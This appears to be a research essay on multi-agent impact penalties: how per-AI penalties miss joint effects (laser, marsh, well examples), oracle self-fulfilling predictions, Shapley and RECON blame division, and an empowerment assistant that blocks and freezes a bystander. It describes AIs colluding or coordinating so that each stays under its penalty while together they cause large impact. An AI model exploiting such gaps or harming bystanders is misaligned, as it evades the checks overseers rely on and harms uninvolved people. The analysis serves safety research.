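The laser design needs a specially built utility function, but the backup problem can arise with ordinary impact penalties. The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines remove only the penalized agent's actions, so the other AIs stay on. If the forecast runs long enough for the other AI to take over, the marsh is dry in the baseline too. An AI could also create the problem by building its own backup.

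People can also act as the backup, by trying again if an AI fails to start. A critic of Armstrong and Levinstein's method described a case in which people would respond to such a failure by starting a similar AI three months later. Each AI could plan to build a device that goes off four months after the first AI's starting date. The device would then go off on the same day whether or not the first AI started, so the first AI would have no impact compared with its own absence.

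To make the AI disregard such later attempts, Armstrong and Levinstein would adapt a method from *Acausal trade barriers*, which subtracts from an AI's utility whatever it would have expected if it had never started. In its example, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. If both cooperate, each makes ten of the item the other wants. If neither does, each makes one of the item it wants itself. The first AI would get the ten paperclips even if it had never started, so the subtraction reduces the value of cooperation to 0, while making its own paperclip is still worth 1. The AIs therefore stop cooperating, as intended. But for the marsh, subtracting what would have happened anyway is the mistake, so the adapted method would have to do something different.

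Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, found a similar problem with oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. An oracle can make its prediction come true, for instance by forecasting a rise in share prices that leads people to buy and so pushes prices up. To prevent this, designers could train the oracle to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. But suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask such an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but takes into account that people will see the other's. Together, the two oracles can still make a self-fulfilling prediction.

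Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding this requires each oracle to predict a world where no oracles exist or could exist. Designers can train an oracle to ignore its own influence by hiding a small share of its answers and training it only on those cases. They can't hide all the world's oracles in the same way, and Rubi and Johannes know of no other way to train an oracle to predict such a world. It is also unclear which systems to count as oracles, since many ordinary programs make predictions that affect events. Designers who want an impact penalty to treat every other AI as off would likewise have to decide which systems count as AIs.

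### Where each assumption fails

The table shows the change in the world on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the asteroid is deflected or the marsh is drained. The last row adds a case in which each AI drains a separate pond and neither affects the other's work.

| Case | Neither active | One active | Both active | Marginal effect of each, others off | Marginal effect of each, others on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
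| Laser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Marsh | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two ponds | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total impact is 1 in all three cases. If each AI assumes the other is off, the summed penalty is 0 for the laser and 2 for the marsh. If each assumes the other is on, it is 2 for the laser and 0 for the marsh. The summed penalty equals the total impact under both assumptions only for the two ponds.

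"Others off" misses effects that need both AIs, because neither AI produces them alone. If either AI could produce the effect, "others on" misses it, because removing one AI changes nothing. More accurate measurement wouldn't help, since every zero in the table is correct for what the designers chose to measure.

The triangle inequality doesn't protect against this because the comparisons don't form a chain from the world with neither AI to the world with both. A complete chain would go from neither AI to Alice alone, and then to both. The first step is Alice's marginal effect with Bob off, and the second is Bob's with Alice on. These effects are 0 and 1 for the laser, 1 and 0 for the marsh, and 0.5 each for the ponds, so they add up to 1 in all three cases. When both AIs make the same assumption about whether the other is on, the designers measure one kind of step twice and leave out the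 other. The chain corrects the sum, but it puts the whole penalty for the laser on Bob and for the marsh on Alice, although the two AIs do equivalent work.

### Making AIs indifferent to one another

To stop a series of low-impact AIs from having a large impact together, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence and outputs. If this means each AI acts as if the others were off, it is the same indifference that lets Alice and Bob deflect the asteroid.

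It does solve the backup problem. If Alice ignores the worlds in which Bob is on, the baseline no longer includes Bob draining the marsh, so Alice draining it counts as an impact of 1. If the penalty allows each AI an impact of at most 0.1, neither drains the marsh.

Indifference should also discourage some deliberate cooperation. If Alice cares only about worlds where Bob is off, a plan that needs Bob's help is worth nothing to Alice. This responds to a commenter's warning on *Reduced impact AI* that AIs working on separate parts of a problem could collude to produce their outputs as if they were one AI.

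When the two AIs' effects are independent, draining each pond counts as 0.5 whether the other AI is on or off. If each AI has an allowance of 0.5, they can drain both ponds, and only a limit on their combined impact would stop them.

Indifference makes matters worse for harms that need several AIs. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that carry shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot doesn't block the way for people, but several with large shelves can. Suppose two are enough. This is like the laser case, except that the combined effect is unwanted. A robot that assumes the other is on can tell that its own shelf will block the corridor, while a robot that is indifferent to the other treats the corridor as clear and enters. If both are indifferent, they block the corridor without colluding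 or wanting it blocked.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian's approach is the opposite of indifference. A central monitor calculates a penalty for what all the robots do together, then divides it among them according to how much each could have reduced the harm. The shares add up to the joint penalty, so the total still includes the blocked corridor. However, the harm of blocking the corridor has to be specified in advance or learned from people.

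Indifference is also hard to maintain when AIs run one after another. The twentieth AI may find buildings, records and machines left by the first nineteen. If it has to act as if those AIs had never existed, it faces much the same difficulty as the two robots that meet beside the laser.

Armstrong and Levinstein call their suggestion a patch for one particular problem and say that a proof that no other problems remain would be very useful. They warn that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of any more reasons why it is unsafe, even though it may still be unsafe.

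With two AIs, designers could avoid both failures by calculating each AI's effect under both assumptions and penalizing the larger effect. The penalties would add up to 2 for the laser, 2 for the marsh and 1 for the ponds, so their sum would never be less than the total impact. This would also stop the AIs from deflecting the asteroid unless the designers made an exception.

Even this can fail with three AIs. Suppose any two of them can drain the marsh, but one alone cannot. An AI makes no difference if the other two are off, because it can't drain the marsh alone, or if they are on, because they can drain it without help. Both comparisons give an impact of zero for every AI, though together they drain the marsh. The same thing can happen in larger groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a hundred fishermen who wipe out a lake's fish if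 ten or more of them overfish.

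## A hundred copies drawing on one resource

As the number of copies grows, it becomes more likely that no single copy makes a difference. A simple invented example shows how much the summed penalty can then differ from the total impact. Its figures come from calculation, not experiment.

### A collapse at the fiftieth withdrawal

Suppose 100 copies of an AI each draw water once from the same well, and the well collapses at the 50th withdrawal. Total impact is 0 if the well survives and 1 if it collapses, so the 100 copies together have a total impact of 1.

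If the other copies are off, one copy's withdrawal raises the total from 0 to 1. The well survives either way, so the copy's marginal effect is 0. If the others are on, its withdrawal raises the total from 99 to 100. The well collapses either way, so the marginal effect is again 0. The summed penalty is 0 under both assumptions. Penalizing the larger of the two effects, which worked for two AIs, also gives 0.

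If only 50 copies run, each one makes the difference between 49 withdrawals and 50, which is enough to collapse the well. Each copy's penalty, measured with the other 49 running, is 1, so the penalties sum to 50 for a total impact of 1. A designer who added copies one at a time would see a summed penalty of 0 up to the 49th copy, 50 at the 50th, and 0 from the 51st on, even though the well has collapsed.

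The threshold causes this problem. If each withdrawal instead lowered the water by 1 per cent of a full well, every copy's marginal effect would be 0.01 whether the others were on or off, and the 100 penalties would add up to the total impact of 1. Many resources probably fall between these two cases. If damage is proportional to the square of the number of withdrawals and reaches 1 at 100 withdrawals, the penalties add up to 0.01 with the others off and 1.99 with the others on. If it is proportional to the square root instead, they add up to 10 with the others off and about 0.5 with the others on.

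Not knowing the threshold can help. If the collapse is equally likely to come at any withdrawal from the 1st to the 100th, each copy has a 1 per cent chance of causing it under either assumption, and the expected penalties add up to 1. But if the designer knows that the threshold lies between 40 and 60, the chance is zero again under both assumptions.

### Penalties that add up

One way to get the right sum is to extend the chain used for Alice and Bob, penalizing each copy for what it adds to those before it. Let $v(S)$ be the total impact when only the copies in the set $S$ run. The penalty for copy $i$ is

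$$p_i = v(\{1,\dots,i\}) - v(\{1,\dots,i-1\}).$$

For the well, the 50th copy gets a penalty of 1 and every other copy gets 0, so the penalties add up to the total impact of 1. The sum matches the total exactly only if a copy that repairs damage gets a negative penalty; otherwise, it can exceed the total.

The designer has to know which copies exist and what the earlier ones would do without the later ones. For 100 copies, this takes 101 forecasts, one for each number of copies from zero to 100. As with Alice and Bob, which copy bears the penalty also depends on an arbitrary order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related point that some outcomes have no single point of failure, and that investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions to find out who caused them if the logs are poor.

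The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, removes the arbitrary order by averaging over all possible orders. With $n$ copies, the share of copy $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

where $S$ runs over every set of copies that leaves out copy $i$. For the well, a copy makes a difference only in the orders that put it 50th. That is one order in a hundred, so each copy's share is 0.01. If only 50 copies run, each share is 0.02. For the marsh that any two of three AIs can drain, each AI's share is one third. A copy that never affects the outcome has a share of zero.

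In general, the designer needs a forecast for every possible set of copies, and 100 copies have about $10^{30}$ sets. If the copies are interchangeable, only the number running matters, and 101 forecasts are enough. Otherwise the designer can sample orders at random. Sampling 10,000 orders would take up to a million forecasts, and the estimate of each share in the well example would typically be off by about a tenth. The estimated shares would still sum to exactly the total, because the penalties add up to the total within every order.

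Recent work uses the Shapley value to explain outcomes in groups of agents. Triantafyllou et al. (2025), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use it to divide the part of an action's effect that passes through the later choices of other agents. They tested the method in a gridworld with agents assisted by language models and in a simulator of sepsis treatment. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to settings where outcomes are partly random, and proves that an agent's share doesn't fall when its influence increases.

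The method that takes the least computation is to treat all the copies as one fleet and compare the actual world with the world in which no copy runs. This needs only two forecasts and gives the total impact directly. But the designer has to know what the world would be like without any of the copies, which may be very hard after a few years, when people have reorganized their work around the fleet.

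| | Summed penalty, 100 copies, threshold | Summed penalty, 50 copies, threshold | Summed penalty, 100 copies, proportional damage | Forecasts for 100 different copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy, others off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| Each copy, others on | 0 | 50 | 1 | 101 |
| Each copy after those before it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | about $10^{30}$ |
| Whole fleet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

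Total impact is 1 in all three cases.

### The right sum and the wrong decision

A correct sum doesn't ensure that the copies make good decisions. Suppose each withdrawal is worth 0.015 to the owner and the penalty weight is 1. The best plan is for 49 copies to withdraw, which is worth 0.735 and leaves the well intact. If all 100 withdraw, the owner gains 1.5 but loses the well, which is worth 1, for a net gain of only 0.5.

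Ordered penalties lead to the best plan. The first 49 copies withdraw without penalty, and every later copy holds back because its withdrawal would incur a penalty of 1. With Shapley shares, the result depends on what the copies expect one another to do. If 49 have withdrawn, the next copy's share would be 0.02, so it holds back. But a copy that expects the other 99 to withdraw faces a share of only 0.01, so it withdraws too. Capping each copy's share at, say, 0.1 wouldn't stop this.

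The whole-fleet penalty works well if a single controller decides for every copy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates a 1996 result that agents that share a goal and can all see the full state of the world face the same planning problem as a single agent. Treated as a single agent, the fleet takes one action per step, and its no-op is every copy doing nothing. In a world that changes only when the fleet acts, the triangle inequality applies to the fleet's penalties just as it did to one robot's.

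If the copies choose separately, this reasoning no longer guarantees a good result. Suppose each copy has the whole fleet's penalty deducted from its own reward. When the other 99 withdraw, the deduction is 1 whatever the last copy does, so it loses nothing by withdrawing too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* warns that the outcome can be arbitrarily bad if agents follow different joint plans, even when those plans are equally good. In one of its examples, a central controller immediately gets the best payoff, while two greedy learners settle on the worst stable outcome. For the well, there are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose which 49 copies withdraw.

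### Copies that decide alike

Copies of one AI usually share weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training that determine its behaviour, so they tend to make the same decision in the same situation.

Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of deciding to withdraw. If the copies decide independently, about ten of them withdraw, and the chance that 50 or more do is below one in $10^{23}$. If a shared observation determines every copy's decision, all 100 withdraw together 10 per cent of the time, and the well collapses. A designer who tested a single copy couldn't tell these cases apart. The usual marginal effects don't reveal the difference either. In the second case, expected total impact is 0.1, but each copy's marginal effect is still zero, because the other 99 withdraw whenever it does.

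Arguably, a copy should treat its choice as deciding what all 100 copies do. Each copy's effect is then the difference between 100 withdrawals and none, which is 1, so the effects add up to 100 even though the total impact is only 1. That sum is far too large as a measure of impact, but the reasoning could create a good incentive. Under the whole-fleet penalty, such a copy expects a penalty of 1 if it withdraws and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't withdraw.

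Armstrong and Levinstein, whose baseline is the world in which an AI's starting signal fails, touch on this choice in a footnote, where they note that a designer might prefer to compare only what the signal causes and ignore what it is evidence for. If each copy has its own signal and the signals fail independently, one failure is no evidence about the other copies, and the baseline still contains 99 of them. If a single signal starts the whole fleet, its failure leaves no copies running, so their method becomes a whole-fleet comparison.

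Ordered penalties and Shapley shares compare copies that run with copies that don't, so their definitions still apply when the copies share weights. But if the copies always act together, the forecasts these methods need are harder to check, because the records contain only days with no withdrawals and days with 100, never a day with 49. The whole-fleet comparison needs only the two recorded cases. Copies with the same weights also make the same mistakes. If they all wrongly predict that the well can survive 150 withdrawals, all of these methods give a penalty of zero.

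Identical copies also need a way to behave differently if exactly 49 are to withdraw. If each copy chooses independently at random, with a 0.49 probability of withdrawing, the well collapses about 46 per cent of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.38 reduces that to about 1 per cent but forgoes about eleven safe withdrawals on average. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), which is about robots finding paths around one another, gives the general reason, which is that agents choosing independently can't reproduce a plan that links their actions, even if each has learned exactly how often to take each action. A simple remedy for the well is to number the copies when they start and let only the first 49 withdraw.

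### Dividing blame among robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested their method of dividing a joint penalty according to blame in simulations with up to 100 robots. Each robot first plans for its own task. An algorithm called RECON then calculates each robot's share of the penalty, and the robots plan again with their shares as a second objective.

A robot uses the penalty only to choose among plans that are as good, or nearly as good, for its task. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore limit the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. If each copy's task were to draw water from the well, all 100 would still draw it.

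In RECON's formula, $R(s)$ is the joint penalty in state $s$ and $R^*$ is the largest joint penalty possible. The share $B_i$ of robot $i$ is

$$b_i = \tfrac12\Big(R^* + \varepsilon + R(s) - \min_{s'} R(s')\Big), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R(s).$$

The minimum covers the states the robot could have caused by changing only features that matter for the harm, such as the size of the shelf it carries. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Because the formula divides by the sum of all the $b_j$, the shares add up to the joint penalty.

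This works even when no single robot could have changed the outcome. If RECON divided the blame for the collapsed well, the minimum would equal $R(s)$ for every copy, because no single copy could have prevented the collapse. The term $R^*$ keeps each $b_i$ above zero, and each copy's share would be 0.01. But $R^*$ also assigns blame to copies that did nothing. If 50 copies withdrew water and 50 stood idle, the idle ones would receive a third of the blame. The Shapley value would assign them none, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian say it requires too much computation for a few hundred agents.

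Their simulations used three gridworlds, with five versions of each:

- Underwater robots collect chemical samples on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Several robots carrying samples close to coral can damage it.
- Kitchen robots cook soup and clean on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Food suffers if they handle it near the garbage bins.
- Warehouse robots carry shelves on a grid of the same size, where several of them can block a narrow corridor.

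The comparisons included robots that ignored side effects and a "difference reward", which normally blames each robot for how much the harm would change if that robot were removed. Another added a term to each robot's reward for the blame that fell on the others. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested two extended versions of RECON that learned to predict penalties in situations the original plans hadn't produced. These predictions matter because a robot that changes its plan may cause a new kind of harm.

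In tests with 25 robots, those assigned the most blame got new plans first. In the coral and warehouse worlds, the harm levelled off once half the robots had new plans, while in the kitchen it kept falling. The difference reward helped in the coral world but did no better than ignoring side effects in the other two. The extended versions of RECON reduced harm the most. Replanning for all the robots instead of half cut the remaining harm by more than 60 per cent. Between 10 and 100 robots, computing time grew roughly in proportion to their number.

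These results are encouraging about scale but provide little evidence about thresholds. The simulated penalty for $N$ robots in the same situation is proportional to $\log(\alpha N + 1)$, so the first robot adds the most. With $\alpha = 1$, one robot alone causes 29 per cent as much harm as ten together, and no positive $\alpha$ brings this below 10 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a robot does negligible harm by itself. Changing half of the copies is also not always enough. With 100 copies at the well, 50 withdrawals would remain, and the well would still collapse.

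The comparison with the difference reward is also weaker than it looks. Rustagi and Saisubramanian changed its formula for their setting, saying they wanted to assign blame aggressively. But the printed formula subtracts the highest penalty the robot could have caused, which gives the robot the least blame. If their code does the same, that change may explain the poor results.

A deeper problem is that each robot plans with a penalty that depends only on its own situation. A robot in a given corridor may do no harm when the corridor is otherwise empty and a great deal when it is full. The blame shares add up correctly for a given joint state, but fixed individual penalties can't add up correctly for every combination of robots. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a small example with two broken components,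 either of which would keep a system running if repaired. The best plan is to repair only one, but a method that scores each repair separately and adds the scores will repair both.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024), simulated robots that make too much noise when neighbours push boxes at the same time, and painting robots that crowd a corridor. People would approve or reject joint actions, and a model would learn the penalty from their answers. The experiment compared dividing each penalty equally within the group of robots that caused it with having neighbouring robots choose their actions together. The equal share is also the Shapley value if the group's members are interchangeable.

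Choosing together worked better than equal division. With six box-pushing robots, it removed 60 per cent of the side effects instead of about 50 per cent, and the robots lost 2.6 per cent of the value of their own tasks instead of 9.5 per cent. With seven robots on larger grids, it removed 90 per cent of the side effects but reduced task value by 36 per cent. Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that this kind of coordination can become intractable for large groups. Choudhury and colleagues tested only four to seven robots, and assumed that each side effect involved a small group known in advance.

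### When each copy looks after its own user

All these methods assume that the measure covers everyone who might be harmed. A company might instead have each copy protect its own user's options. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests what happens to other people when an assistant protects one person's options.

Their gridworlds contain an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and both can stand on the same goal square, so neither has to lose for the other to win. The assistant doesn't know their goals. It learns to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much control a person has over what happens next:

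$$\mathcal{E}(s) = I(A_T; S_T \mid s).$$

Empowerment is the mutual information between the person's actions $A_T$ and their position $S_T$ after $T$ steps, which measures how much knowing the actions helps predict where the person ends up. Someone locked in a room has little empowerment, and having the key would increase it. The assistant estimates empowerment by simulating a user who moves at random.

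In the first world, a box traps the user in a corner. The assistant pushes the box aside and blocks a hallway that the bystander needs. Stepping out of the way would have helped the user equally well. The bystander also lost empowerment in three other worlds, where the assistant could only push boxes, could move any box from a distance, or could also freeze the bystander for four steps. In the last world, the assistant learned to use the freeze more and more often, though its objective did not include the bystander. Using three simpler measures of the user's options led to the same harm.

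Yang and colleagues then moved the goals and keys in the first world to make 110 layouts, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. This doesn't mean that such harm is nearly universal, because they designed the original layout by hand, with a narrow hallway and a trapped user, and they say the harm requires a bottleneck of this kind. They also measured losses against an assistant that acts at random, which may itself get in people's way, so the figures don't quite measure total impact relative to the inaction baseline.

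They also prove a condition under which small losses add up. Suppose the assistant takes actions that help the user but harm the bystander, with a total frequency that exceeds the random assistant's by $\eta$. If each such action harms the bystander by at least $\delta$, and everything else the assistant does differently benefits the bystander by at most $\varepsilon$, the bystander's total loss is at least $\eta\delta - \varepsilon$. For example, if the assistant takes 20 more such actions than the random assistant, each causing a loss of 0.01, and the offsetting benefit is at most 0.05, the bystander loses at least 0.15.

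With many copies, every user is also a bystander to the other users' copies. Suppose each of 100 copies raises its own user's options by 0.05 and lowers those of each other user by 0.001. Each copy measures a gain of 0.05, for a total of 5. But each user gains 0.05 from one copy and loses 0.099 to the other 99, so the actual total is a loss of 4.9. These numbers are invented, and Yang and colleagues tested only one assistant at a time. An impact penalty would also give a copy less reason to seek new options for its user than Yang and colleagues' objective did. But a penalty that measured only that user's options would still leave out the hallway.

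Yang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by having the assistant increase the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served only the user. Yang and colleagues expect the approach to be difficult with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions each of them can take. In a fleet with 100 users, each copy would have to estimate what actions all 100 can take.
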